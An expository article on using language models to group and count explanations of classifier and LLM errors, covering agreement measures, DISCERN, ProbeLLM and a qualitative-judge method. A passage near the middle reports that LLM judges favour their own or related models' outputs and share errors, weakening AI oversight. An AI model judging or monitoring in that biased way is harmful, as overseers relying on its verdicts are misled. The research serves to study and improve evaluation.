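# Using a language model to categorise explanations of classifier errors, and the bias this can introduce

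## What failure explanations are and how they become categories

In error analysis, a researcher collects the items that a system got wrong, works out why it failed on each, sorts the explanations into categories and reports how many items fall into each category. The system may be a classifier, which gives each text one label from a set, or a language model that writes free text. People used to do all the reading, but many researchers now give part or all of it to a separate language model, and some ask the failing model itself.

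The method starts with failure explanations, each a free-text statement of why a system got one item wrong. An interpreter model is a language model that reads errors or their explanations and writes, groups or names the reasons. Papers often report the final counts of these reasons as findings about why a system fails, but the counts depend on a series of judgements, and interpreter models make mistakes too.

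### From one failed text to a count

Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025), in *FLARE*, asked GPT-4 Turbo to sort 900 texts about elections into six kinds of manipulation, including conspiracy, trolling and polarization. The model had to answer with a label, a colon and a short explanation. One of the texts began "Tennessee is certainly leading the country in innovation". Over repeated runs, the model returned "Classification: None", a remark that the text contained no manipulation, and "Not Applicable". None of these answers fitted both the format and the six labels, so the final result for the text was "Inconclusive".

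The first step is to decide what counts as an error and select the errors. Madhavan and colleagues selected all 533 "Inconclusive" results. These included outputs such as "Classification: Conspiracy", where the label may have been right and only the extra word was wrong, but excluded every text to which the model had given a well-formed but mistaken label. If there are too many errors to read, the researcher must also take a sample. *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues, 2021) lists three ways to do this, which are sampling at random, picking particular kinds of input, and picking outputs by their scores. Random sampling gives the least biased picture, while hard or low-scoring cases yield more errors per hour of reading.

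The next step is to explain each error. For the Tennessee text, the researchers wrote that the model had used labels outside the six categories. That is true, but the text also seems, judging by its opening, to be harmless boosterism, and none of the six categories was for text without manipulation. Whoever writes the explanation has to choose which of these facts matters.

The next steps are to group the explanations and name the groups. Madhavan and colleagues put the Tennessee text under "Parsing Error", together with outputs that had stray prefixes or inconsistent formatting. The text might instead have gone into either of two categories for neutral content that the model mishandled, but they assigned each failure only its dominant category. Readers who never see the text have to rely on the category name to understand the failure, and "parsing error" suggests a technical fault in processing.

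With a zero-shot prompt, which gives instructions but no worked examples, there were 13 failures and no parsing errors. With a few-shot prompt, which adds two labelled examples per category, there were 476 failures, of which 337 were parsing errors. Madhavan and colleagues suggested from these counts that a better format specification, or some processing of the output afterwards, could perhaps remove the 337 parsing errors, while the 34 few-shot failures under "Misclassification" might need further training of the model or better examples.

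A stricter format is probably good advice for many of the 337, but it looks doubtful for the Tennessee text. It might well have produced a tidy label, but if the text contains no manipulation, any of the six labels would have been wrong. A seventh label would be the better fix. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) helps describe this gap by distinguishing the failures somebody observed, the categories a researcher chose for them, the hidden failure modes that the categories approximate, and the interventions an engineer can make. Published counts give the number of chosen categories, which depends on how finely the researcher divided the failures, and one intervention typically covers several categories.

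### Who writes the explanation

The explanation can come from the system that made the error. Tong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Learn from Previous Mistakes?*, collected wrong answers by Google's PaLM 2 to a very large set of reasoning questions. They showed PaLM 2 each wrong answer beside the reference answer and asked it to explain the mistake. They extracted keywords from these explanations, had a language model propose general categories to cover the keywords, and reviewed the resulting groups by hand.

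The paper's printed example has a wrong reference answer. The question asks which meridian crosses Europe, Africa, Asia and several oceans, and the reference answer is "the Cimarron meridian", a surveying line in the Oklahoma Panhandle. PaLM 2 had answered "the 180th meridian", which is also wrong, and its explanation attributed the error to a basic misunderstanding of geography. The explanation assumed that the reference answer was correct. An explainer who is told that an answer is correct will tend to explain why the response differs from it, even when the reference is wrong.

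Alternatively, a separate interpreter model can make the diagnosis. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the input, the reference answer and a smaller model's failed output, and asked for the most important issue. They also had people diagnose the same failures. In one case, the person wrote that the output had stopped early because it hit the maximum length, while GPT-4o wrote that the answer gave an incomplete and misaligned overview compared with the reference. Chirkova and colleagues regard both as correct, but a developer could learn which setting to change only from the person's diagnosis.

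Category names lose detail too. On a task of rewriting toxic Russian sentences politely, the person called one group of failures "Generation in En instead of Ru", while GPT-4o's report listed a "Language Preservation Failure". Someone reading only the second name would have to check the data to learn which language had replaced which.

Researchers usually judge the other two explanations against a person's diagnosis, but any of the three, including the person's, may miss the real cause. As van Miltenburg and colleagues point out, the output alone does not reliably show how an error came about.

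Even if people do error analysis well, they rarely do it, which is the main reason to use a model. Van Miltenburg and colleagues examined papers from three conferences on natural language generation that presented a system producing text. They found error analyses in none of 16 such papers from 2010, one of 20 from 2015 and four of 35 from 2020. *Barriers and enabling factors for error analysis in NLG research*, a later survey of the field by van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues with 72 responses, found little hostility to the practice. Of 23 respondents who had carried out an error analysis, 22 would consider doing another. Respondents lacked resources, chiefly time. Chirkova and colleagues give the same reason for automating the work, and add that developers rely too much on scores. Madhavan and colleagues, who developed their categories by reading failures by hand, name automation as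 a priority for the future. Tong and colleagues worked with more than half a million questions, too many for a person to read.

### Open grouping and fixed taxonomies

A taxonomy is a list of failure categories with their definitions. In open grouping, the researcher starts without a taxonomy and derives the categories from the failures. In assignment to a fixed taxonomy, the categories already exist, and the annotator only decides which category each failure belongs to. An annotator model is a language model that does this task, assigning labels from a given set to texts.

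Open grouping comes from the social sciences, where researchers have long used it to analyse interviews and free-text answers. Van Miltenburg and colleagues applied it to their own survey by reading the answers, giving each a short descriptive label (open coding), and then developing broader themes from the labels (axial coding). Madhavan and colleagues developed their seven categories similarly, after setting aside the obvious parsing errors. Fixed lists come more from linguistics, where scholars classified language learners' mistakes by type. Engineers later did the same with software errors.

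Open grouping can reveal a kind of failure that nobody expected, but a second analyst may group the same failures differently, which makes the two sets of counts hard to compare. A fixed taxonomy makes systems comparable but forces every failure into a predefined category, even when none fits. Recent automated methods often combine the approaches. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), a model writes a free-form label for each error, merges the labels into categories, and then assigns each error to a category. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses an embedding model to turn each failure into a list of numbers, so that similar failures lie close together. An algorithm then finds the dense regions, and a language model only describes what the failures in each region have in common.

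### Random and systematic error

Human and automated annotators both make mistakes, and the kind of mistake matters more than the number. Random errors have no pattern. If an annotator wrongly adds failures to a category about as often as it wrongly leaves them out, the errors largely cancel, and a bigger sample brings the count closer to the truth. Systematic errors lean in one direction or vary with some feature of the text, such as its length or topic. A bigger sample then makes the count more precise but doesn't correct the bias.

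Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, used a simulation with known true labels to show how random and systematic labelling errors differ. They generated 3,000 items with five possible labels, corrupted the labels to imitate a careless annotator, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the other 1,000. When the corruption was random, the network scored better against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, because it had learned the real pattern and ignored the noise. When the simulated annotator overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. With enough overuse, the network scored higher against the corrupted labels than against the true ones, and a researcher without the true labels would have seen only the higher score.

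In this literature, "bias" can mean any systematic error in measurement, as when an annotator model assigns the label "parsing error" too often. It can also mean, more narrowly, unequal treatment of social groups, as when a model judges the same failure more harshly if the text contains a name associated with one ethnic group.

### Cohen's kappa

The usual way to check a set of labels is to have two annotators label the same items and see how often they agree. Suppose both read 100 failures, and each labels 80 "parsing error" and 20 "other".

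| | B: parsing error | B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: parsing error | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| A: other | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 74 + 14 = 88 failures, so observed agreement is 0.88. But two people who labelled at random, each using "parsing error" 80% of the time, would also agree often. Both would pick "parsing error" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of cases and both "other" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which makes chance agreement 0.68. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators reached:

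κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.20 / 0.32 ≈ 0.63

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one category dominates, as parsing errors did in the few-shot results above. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the example of a category that holds 95% of the items. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, so annotators who agree on 90% of items do slightly worse than chance.

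Standards differ on whether 0.63 is good. It counts as "substantial" on one common scale and "moderate" on a stricter one by McHugh, which *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* recommends for settings where errors have serious consequences. Computational linguists have often treated 0.8 as the threshold for sound data and 0.67 as the lowest tolerable value.

A more serious limitation is that kappa does not separate random from systematic disagreement. In the table, the 12 disagreements split evenly, six each way. If A had instead labelled all 12 "parsing error" and B had labelled them all "other", A would have counted 86 parsing errors and B 74, but observed agreement would still be 0.88 and kappa about 0.63. Reidsma and Carletta therefore advise researchers to look at how annotators disagree as well as how often. In their simulation, when the real pattern in the data was weak, overuse of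 a label could inflate the network's score even at a kappa above 0.8.

High agreement between annotators does not show that their labels are correct. Artstein and Poesio compare annotators to two witnesses who share a prejudice, who may agree entirely and both be wrong. The comparison applies with some force to two language models that learned from much the same text. Van Miltenburg and colleagues report that some qualitative researchers object to pursuing high agreement, because it presumes that there is one objective reading and can make the analyst miss insights that no strict taxonomy would capture.

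### The adjusted Rand index

Kappa requires both annotators to use the same labels. In open grouping they do not, so a person may end up with five groups and a model with eight, under names that do not correspond. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) can still compare the two groupings because it does not depend on the names. It is based on whether both groupings put each pair of failures together or both keep them apart.

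A person sorts six failures, numbered 1 to 6, into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. An interpreter model puts failure 4 in the first group instead, giving {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}. Six failures make 15 pairs. The person groups 6 of these pairs together and the model groups 7. Both group the same 4 pairs together (1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 5–6), and both separate the same 6. They therefore agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, so the plain Rand index is 0.67.

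As with kappa, some of this is luck. If the group sizes stay fixed and the items fall into them at random, the expected number of pairs that both groupings join is 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8. The formula, which Gates (2025), in *Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity*, sets out in these terms, subtracts that number from the pairs actually joined by both. It then divides by the largest improvement on chance that the index allows for, taking the average of the two annotators' totals as the ceiling:

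ARI = (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 1.2 / 3.7 ≈ 0.32

An ARI of 1 means the two groupings are identical, and 0 means they are no more alike than expected by chance. ARI is kappa calculated on pairs of items, with each pair labelled "together" or "apart". Warrens and van der Hoef (2019) list both measures under a single formula in *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs*.

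Misplacing one failure out of six lowered the index from 1 to 0.32, so the index is unstable on small samples. It also drops when the model makes no mistake but draws a finer distinction than the person did. For example, if the model keeps {1, 2, 3} but splits the other group into {4, 5} and {6}, the ARI is about 0.71. A low value alone therefore doesn't show whether the model misinterpreted the failures or only divided them more finely.

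In large samples, the adjusted Rand index (ARI) has a different problem. Warrens and van der Hoef show that it mostly reflects agreement on the large groups and hardly reflects agreement on the small ones, because the number of pairs in a group grows with the square of its size. For example, the 337 few-shot parsing errors that Madhavan and colleagues sorted form 56,616 pairs, while the seven they attributed to incomplete input form only 21. An interpreter model could scatter those seven across the other categories, losing that kind of failure altogether, and the ARI would barely change.

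## Describing what a classifier's errors have in common: DISCERN

A classifier can be accurate overall and still fail on most texts of one kind, such as news stories about internet regulation. *DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, October 2024) is an early full system for finding such kinds of text and describing each one in a sentence. Menon and Srivastava tested it on two small text classifiers, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. The language models that wrote and checked the descriptions date from around the start of 2024, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

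### From clusters to descriptions

DISCERN starts with validation texts, whose true labels are known, and separates them by label. An embedding model places texts with similar meanings close together, and a clustering algorithm merges neighbouring texts into groups until the remaining groups are too far apart. A group typically holds 10 to 60 texts. DISCERN keeps every group in which the classifier's error rate is higher than its error rate over the whole validation set.

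An interpreter model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, reads the texts in such a group along with their true label and writes a one-line description of what they share. Its first drafts tend to be too broad. For example, "news about technology" would fit a failing group of technology stories, but also all the technology stories the classifier gets right.

An annotator model, the open-weight Mixtral 8x7B, therefore tests each draft by reading one text at a time and answering yes or no to whether the description fits. Some texts come from the failing group and the rest from other groups with the same true label. GPT-3.5 then receives the outside texts that its description wrongly covered and writes a narrower version. The loop stops when the description fits more than 80% of the texts inside the group and less than 20% of those outside, or after five rounds. Menon and Srivastava later used only the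 descriptions that met both thresholds.

One failing group came from AG News, a collection of news stories sorted by category. The group included stories about a judge striking down a Pennsylvania law on blocking websites and cable companies fighting city-run broadband. GPT-3.5's first draft was "Sci/Tech news articles discuss legal and regulatory challenges in internet and technology sectors". In the final version, such issues are "debated in various news articles". Menon and Srivastava count the mention of debate as a gain in precision, but the gain is small.

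DISCERN described one group of tweets about COVID-19 as "Combatting price gouging and inflated prices during the COVID-19 crisis". Of the three tweets printed beside this description, one is about a money market drying up and another objects to a broadcaster's coverage of welfare payments. Only the third, on rationing food, has much to do with prices. DISCERN relies solely on Mixtral's yes-or-no answers to catch such mismatches.

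### What the descriptions improved

To test whether the descriptions were useful, Menon and Srivastava had GPT-3.5 write new training texts to match them and retrained the classifier. For comparison, they had GPT-3.5 write new texts from the failing examples alone.

Refined descriptions helped most clearly on AG News. DistilBERT started at 75.80% accuracy, and with 1,000 added texts it reached 80.68% without descriptions, 80.96% with first drafts and 83.44% with refined descriptions. On TREC, a set of questions sorted by type, adding texts without descriptions accounted for most of the improvement, raising accuracy from 58.48% to 78.04%. Refined descriptions raised it to 79.21%. Across all three datasets, the advantage of refined descriptions was marginally significant, with a p-value of 0.05 against no descriptions and 0.09 against first drafts. RoBERTa's accuracy on the COVID-19 tweets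 fell with every method, from 55.1% to between 46% and 52%.

Refinement also mattered less with a better interpreter model. When GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, first drafts led to 86.44% on AG News and refined ones to 86.85%. On TREC, first drafts did better, at 81.12% against 79.62%. Refinement may mainly have made up for the weakness of GPT-3.5.

A rise in accuracy is indirect evidence for a description, since extra training texts similar to those the classifier gets wrong can help even if the description doesn't capture what the errors have in common. A more direct test is whether the classifier misclassifies texts that match a description more often than other texts. It misclassified them more often than randomly chosen texts, but less often than the texts on which it was least confident.

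Menon and Srivastava also ran a user study with 24 online workers. Each worker saw either a description of a failing group or some examples from it, and then decided whether new texts belonged to the group. Workers with descriptions were right 79.2% of the time, against 62.5% for those with examples. They also rated the descriptions as more helpful, the only result of the study that the paper marks as even marginally significant. A worker could do this task perfectly without knowing why the classifier failed on the group.

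### Why a second model checks the first

Menon and Srivastava used a different model to test GPT-3.5's descriptions. They wanted to avoid what they call confirmation bias, because they argued that language models tend to favour their own output.

Later work supports that worry, although the size of the effect is disputed. The task closest to Mixtral's is in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), where models gave yes-or-no verdicts on single criteria that a program could check. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it wrongly if it was their own. Using several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

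Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that studies of this bias have mostly measured the effect of question difficulty. If a model gets a question wrong, answers to that question are probably also hard for it to judge, so it may pick its own wrong answer simply because it is uncertain. They compared how often a judge preferred its own wrong answer with how often it preferred another model's wrong answer to the same question. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction. Some models still showed a clear bias. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the largest Qwen2.5 model chose its own wrong answer 62% of the time, and 19 percentage points of that remained after the correction. When judging news summaries, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries less than those of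 other models.

Models may also favour their relatives. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open-weight models judge pairs of answers, and no model judged its own. Their measure keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge:

lift = support from the same-family judge − average support from the other judges

Answers from the Yi family won 49.7% of the available support when a Yi model judged them and 42.1% when models from the other families did, a lift of 7.6 percentage points. All four families had a positive lift, from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Comparing a Yi judge's support for Yi with its support for other families would have shown no bias, because Yi's answers were weaker and the judge's bias only made up the difference. *Play Favorites* (2025), however, reports family bias in GPT and Claude judges but none in Llama or Mistral models.

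These findings suggest that Mixtral was a sensible choice to check GPT-3.5, since it comes from another company. But two unrelated models can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. A model judging another model's answers will mark a mistake as correct if it makes the same mistake itself.

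Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the overlap in models' mistakes with a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa. All nine models they tested as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that small models err in the same direction on the same estimation questions, and that models from the same family are not distinguishably more alike in this than models from different families. If this holds more widely, choosing a checker from another family would do little to avoid shared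 errors.

The way Menon and Srivastava picked Mixtral may have made such blind spots more likely. They tested several open models on whether descriptions fitted texts from ten clusters, and treated GPT-4's answers as correct, citing earlier evidence that GPT-4 agrees well with people. They chose Mixtral because it agreed with GPT-4 most often. But they wanted an evaluator independent of GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 comes from the same company. If GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 misread some texts in the same way, this test would have favoured an evaluator that misread them too. People's answers on the same texts would have been a safer standard.

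Mixtral only decides whether a description fits a text. Even if it always decided correctly, a description could fit every text in a failing group and have nothing to do with why the classifier fails on them.

### Where a classifier fails and why

DISCERN's main limit is that it groups the inputs on which a classifier does badly, which shows where the errors are, but a person still has to infer the reason. The prompt that asks GPT-3.5 for a description contains the texts and their true label, but not the label that the classifier gave them. For the stories about internet regulation, a reader might reasonably guess that words like "judge" and "companies" made the classifier choose politics or business, but the description doesn't show which wrong label it chose.

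A failing group can also include texts that the classifier labelled correctly. DistilBERT got about 24% of the AG News texts wrong, so a group with 30% errors would qualify, even though its description would mostly cover correctly labelled texts. The groups often had much higher error rates than that, with a median of 73% on the tweets, but the rule doesn't require this.

*ProbeLLM*, from February 2026, groups errors by both the question and a description of the mistake. The system writes new test questions for a language model, some on unexplored topics and some as close variants of questions already asked, and collects the wrong answers. GPT-5.2 compares each wrong answer with the reference and describes the mistake. The embedding model then receives the question and this description together. According to the paper, questions alone cluster by topic, which mixes different kinds of error.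 For example, two geometry questions would be grouped together even if the model had misread one and miscalculated the other.

*ProbeLLM* also makes better use of the tested model's successes. To describe a group of failures, it gives the interpreter model a few typical failures and some from the edge of the group, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. DISCERN compares a failing group with other texts regardless of whether the classifier labelled them correctly, so it can't isolate what separates failure from success.

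The drawback is that a failure explanation is GPT-5.2's description of a mistake, and if the description is wrong, the failure may go into the wrong group before any failures are counted. Human raters found about 94% of the reference answers in the generated questions correct, so some explanations may describe errors that never happened. DISCERN's clusters may have other limits, but they don't depend on a model's explanation of what went wrong.

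Topic also seems to influence *ProbeLLM*'s groups, which is unsurprising when the question is still half of the embedding model's input. One group of GPT-5.2's failures is named "Hyperfine Splitting", a subject in spectroscopy. A developer would learn from this group which questions to worry about, much as with DISCERN.

The resulting counts also need careful interpretation. The clustering algorithm leaves out isolated cases, which made up 32% to 51% of the total for the five models with published figures. When the researchers varied the algorithm's settings, pairs of failures that were grouped together under at least one setting were grouped together in 55% to 82% of settings on average, depending on the model. The researchers call this stable. The groups are probably stable enough for finding problems to investigate, but a claim that one kind of failure is twice as common as another would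 need more stable groups.

### Recovering patterns that are known to exist

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (December 2025), Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues used failure patterns they had established beforehand to test whether such methods find real weak spots.

They used two datasets that people had already sorted into topics. MathCAMPS has 4,900 school mathematics problems, each tied to one of 49 teaching standards, and MMLU sorts its questions by subject. For each topic they calculated two figures:

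coverage = wrong answers in the topic / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the topic / right answers in the topic

A topic counted as a known failure pattern if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning one wrong answer for every two right ones. On MathCAMPS, GPT-3.5 had five such topics, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%.

Stringham and colleagues then tried four methods of recovering the patterns from the individual questions. The simplest, Direct, gives GPT-4o all the failed questions and prompts it to find what they share. D5 looks for differences between the failed questions and those the model got right. IntegrAI clusters the questions, describes each cluster and refines the description against similar questions outside it. This makes it the closest of the four to DISCERN, which the researchers did not test. Mapper Graphs builds a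 network of overlapping clusters and merges those with many errors.

OpenAI's o3-mini scored how well each generated description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). A method's recall is its best score for each known pattern, averaged over all the patterns. On the Direct method's output, o3-mini's scores agreed well with a person's (weighted kappa of 0.84).

| Method | MathCAMPS, range over the models tested | MMLU mathematics | MMLU health |
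|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.86–3.92 | 4.47 | 3.50 |
| D5 | 2.40–3.43 | 2.93 | 2.83 |
| IntegrAI | 3.00–3.13 | 2.40 | 2.67 |
| Mapper Graphs | 3.00–3.67 | 4.53 | 1.67 |

After reading the descriptions, Stringham and colleagues judged that a description scoring 4 generally captures a pattern in enough detail, while one scoring 3 often leaves out something important and can mislead. IntegrAI scored below 4 on every set of errors, and Direct came close to 4 on several. The two scores above 4 are less impressive than they seem, because every subject in the mathematics part of MMLU counted as a known failure pattern for GPT-3.5. A method could therefore score well by listing the subjects, without distinguishing weak areas from strong ones.

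Recall also doesn't penalise false patterns, so a method could score well with a long list of mostly wrong descriptions, as long as the list matched each known pattern once. Stringham and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to judge the full set of descriptions a method produces.

The known patterns are topics, too, so the test covers only which topics a model fails on. In a variant, the methods also received the tested model's written reasoning, which might have helped to show how it went wrong, but the results were mixed. D5's recall on Claude 3 Opus's errors fell from 3.33 to 2.42, and in cases like this the descriptions tended to mention a problem's number of steps or general complexity instead of its topic. Those descriptions may have been vague, or some may have been closer to the real cause. The scoring is based only on a match with the topic, so telling these possibilities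 apart would take a causal test, such as changing the number of steps while keeping the topic the same.

Finally, Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people when they would rely on GPT-3.5, before and after showing them descriptions that IntegrAI had generated in an earlier study. Eighteen of the 20 got better at anticipating its failures, although they saw the same 20 questions both times. But participants' accuracy fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios, and from 50% to 8% on questions about machine learning. They had apparently applied descriptions to questions that didn't clearly match them. DISCERN's 20% limit on outside texts is meant to prevent descriptions that are too broad.

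## Grouping explanations one at a time: the qualitative judge

DISCERN groups a classifier's inputs and then describes each group. Chirkova and colleagues reverse the order by having an interpreter model explain each failure and then sort the explanations. Language models used as judges usually return scores. Chirkova and colleagues wanted a list of problems with counts, which a developer could act on, so they called their method a qualitative judge. They published it in June 2025 and tested it with models from 2024 and early 2025.

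### The procedure

The method starts from outputs that scored badly on the task's usual metric. For each one, the interpreter model receives the input, the reference answer, the failed output and a short note on how the metric works. If the failing system looked up documents before answering, the model also receives five of them. The model is prompted to identify one issue per failure, which may lie anywhere, including in the question. It writes a detailed analysis and ends with a one- or two-sentence summary, which becomes the failure explanation.

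The grouping then works through the explanations in turn:

1. The first explanation always starts a category. The model writes a short name and a description of one or two sentences, leaving out names, dates and other details of that particular failure.
2. For the next explanation, the model sees the existing categories and either picks one or answers that none fits. The prompt tells it to pick one only if it is "REALLY sure".
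3. If the model picks a category, the program adds one to its count. If none fits, the model names and describes a new category.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no explanations remain.

A category's description comes from the first explanation in it and doesn't change as others are added. No step merges overlapping categories or moves an early explanation to a better category that appears later. However, each decision is small, and the program does the counting, so the totals always add up.

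### The same explanations in two orders

The following example is invented, and its decisions are ones a model could plausibly make. A system answers questions about train times, and an interpreter model has explained five failures:

- A: The answer gives Sunday's departure time, but the question was about Saturday.
- B: The answer gives the arrival time, but the question asked for the departure time.
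- C: The answer gives a different time from the reference.
- D: The answer leaves out the platform.
- E: The answer doesn't say which platform the train leaves from.

If the model takes the explanations in order from A to E, it first creates a category called "Wrong day" for A. B doesn't fit there, so the model creates "Arrival instead of departure". C might belong in either category but is too vague to tell, so a model that must be really sure before using an existing category creates "Incorrect time". The model then creates "Missing platform" for D and adds E to it.

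If the judge sees C first, it creates the category "Incorrect time", which covers any answer with the wrong time. A and B both fit this category, so the judge puts them there too.

| Order | Resulting categories |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | Missing platform (2), Wrong day (1), Arrival instead of departure (1), Incorrect time (1) |
| C, A, B, D, E | Incorrect time (3), Missing platform (2) |

A developer reading the first report would probably start with the platforms, while one reading the second would probably start with the times. The two groupings have an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of only about 0.29, although both group the same explanations.

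Chirkova and colleagues averaged their grouping results over three runs with different random seeds, but did not report a separate test of order. The closest evidence comes from similar methods for grouping ordinary texts. *LLM-MemCluster* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also has a model reuse or create a category for each text, but lets the model suggest merging categories at any step. Over five random orders of each of six datasets, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the standard deviation of the ARI against the reference categories ranged from 0.02 to 0.04 across datasets. *RAILS* (Oliya, Sawczuk and Białobrzeski, 2026) processes texts in small batches and merges new category names that are nearly the same as old ones. Over three random orders of customer-support tickets, the standard deviation was 0.009.

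These results suggest that order need not matter much, at least for methods that can merge categories. But they only show that the scores against a reference were stable, and two groupings can match a reference equally well while putting different texts together.

The order is also often less random in practice. *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs* (2025) applies a similar add-or-create procedure to clusters of election advertisements and takes them in the order of their arbitrary cluster numbers. Failures from a test log may be sorted by task or date. A researcher can easily check for order effects by shuffling the explanations, repeating the grouping and calculating the ARI between the results.

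### How often the explanations were right

Chirkova and colleagues tested the method on 297 failures from 12 datasets, which covered tasks such as translation, pizza ordering, school mathematics and question answering. They wrote an explanation for each failure themselves and grouped the explanations by hand. They skipped failures with several issues, failures where the reference answer seemed wrong, and failures they lacked the expertise to judge. The remaining failures had fairly clear explanations, but skipping the others removed some of the cases that cause the most trouble in practice. For example, they would have skipped the meridian question that PaLM 2 explained badly, because its reference answer was wrong.

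Claude 3.7 Sonnet then judged whether each of the interpreter model's explanations described the same failure as the person's. It came from a different company than the models whose explanations it judged. Chirkova and colleagues tested several strong commercial models as judges on 50 cases, and the models' verdicts matched a person's in 85% to 90% of them.

By this measure, GPT-4o explained 66.3% of the failures correctly, Gemini 2.0 Flash 65.0% and the open-weight Qwen2.5-32B 68.7%. The gap between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B is about seven failures, which is too few to rank them, especially when the evaluator also makes mistakes. Model size made a clearer difference. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 55.5% and the 1.5-billion version 30.7%.

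Accuracy also varied widely around the average. GPT-4o was right on 94.1% of the pizza-ordering failures but on only 19.0% (4 out of 21) of those from a lifestyle forum. A pizza order must be converted into a string with a fixed format, so comparing the output with the reference will usually reveal a missing topping or an extra drink. A forum question can have many good answers, and an output may fail because of a bad document, a length limit or a mistaken evaluation. Developers therefore can't assume that about two thirds of the explanations will be right on a new task.

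### Illogical diagnoses and misplaced blame

Some of the wrong explanations contradicted the metric. On a set of factual questions in Russian, an output passed if it contained any of the reference answers word for word, so extra text couldn't make it fail. One output failed because it gave a name in English, while the reference gave it in Russian. GPT-4o attributed the failure to extra information about Instagram's own account.

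Claude rejected that explanation, but it accepted others with the same flaw. In one case, the person wrote that the correct answer appeared in a different grammatical form, which prevented an exact match. GPT-4o wrote that additional context had prevented the match. Claude judged that these described the same failure, perhaps because both mentioned a failed match. The 66.3% therefore probably includes some explanations that can't be true.

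The error also carried over into GPT-4o's final report on these questions, which has a category called "Partial Match Error" for outputs that failed although they contained the correct answer within a longer text. The category has a count of two, but under this metric it should be zero. A developer who trusted the report might spend time shortening the answers, which would not help.

GPT-4o also tended to attribute errors to the output when the problem was in the question or the metric. One biomedical question had two reasonable readings, and the output and the reference each answered a different one. GPT-4o's explanation was that the output lacked the exact term "Leishmania species". In a lifestyle question about liqueurs, the person judged that the evaluation had rejected a correct output, while GPT-4o's explanation was a factual error in the output.

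The instructions may contribute to this. They allow the model to attribute a failure to the question, but they also state that the evaluation did not accept the answer, and for several datasets the accompanying note says that the reference is correct. GPT-4o sometimes attributed failures to the evaluation, and its report on the instruction-following dataset puts two failures in a category called "Evaluation Misjudgment". But if a model usually mistakes faults in the metric for faults in the answer, the error is systematic, and a developer may retrain the system instead of fixing the metric.

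### Grouping by increments, in a single prompt and by embeddings

Chirkova and colleagues compared the one-at-a-time procedure with two alternatives. In the first, the interpreter model receives all the explanations in a single prompt and returns the whole report. In the second, an embedding model and a standard clustering algorithm group the explanations.

They tested each method on the real failures and on synthetic data. For the synthetic data, they chose issues and had GPT-4o reword each one many times, which gave sets of 100 to 1,000 explanations whose correct groups were known. The figures below are ARI values.

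| Method | Real failures | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one at a time | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o, single prompt | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, one at a time | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, single prompt | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one at a time | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, single prompt | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Embeddings with K-means | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Embeddings with agglomerative clustering | 0.05 | 0.49 |
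| Embeddings with a Gaussian mixture | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Embeddings with HDBSCAN | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The synthetic task is much easier because it has a correct grouping by design, and a method only has to recognise different wordings of the same issue. GPT-4o does this fairly well, with a score of 0.73. Grouping real failures also requires deciding which similarities matter, and the synthetic score is little evidence of how well a method can do that.

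On the real datasets, which had between 9 and 38 failures each, the two stronger models did about as well with a single prompt as with one explanation at a time. The two methods differed on longer lists, where GPT-4o's score with a single prompt fell from 1 on 100 synthetic explanations to 0.05 on 1,000. This drop may not happen with every model, since Gemini did better on average with a single prompt.

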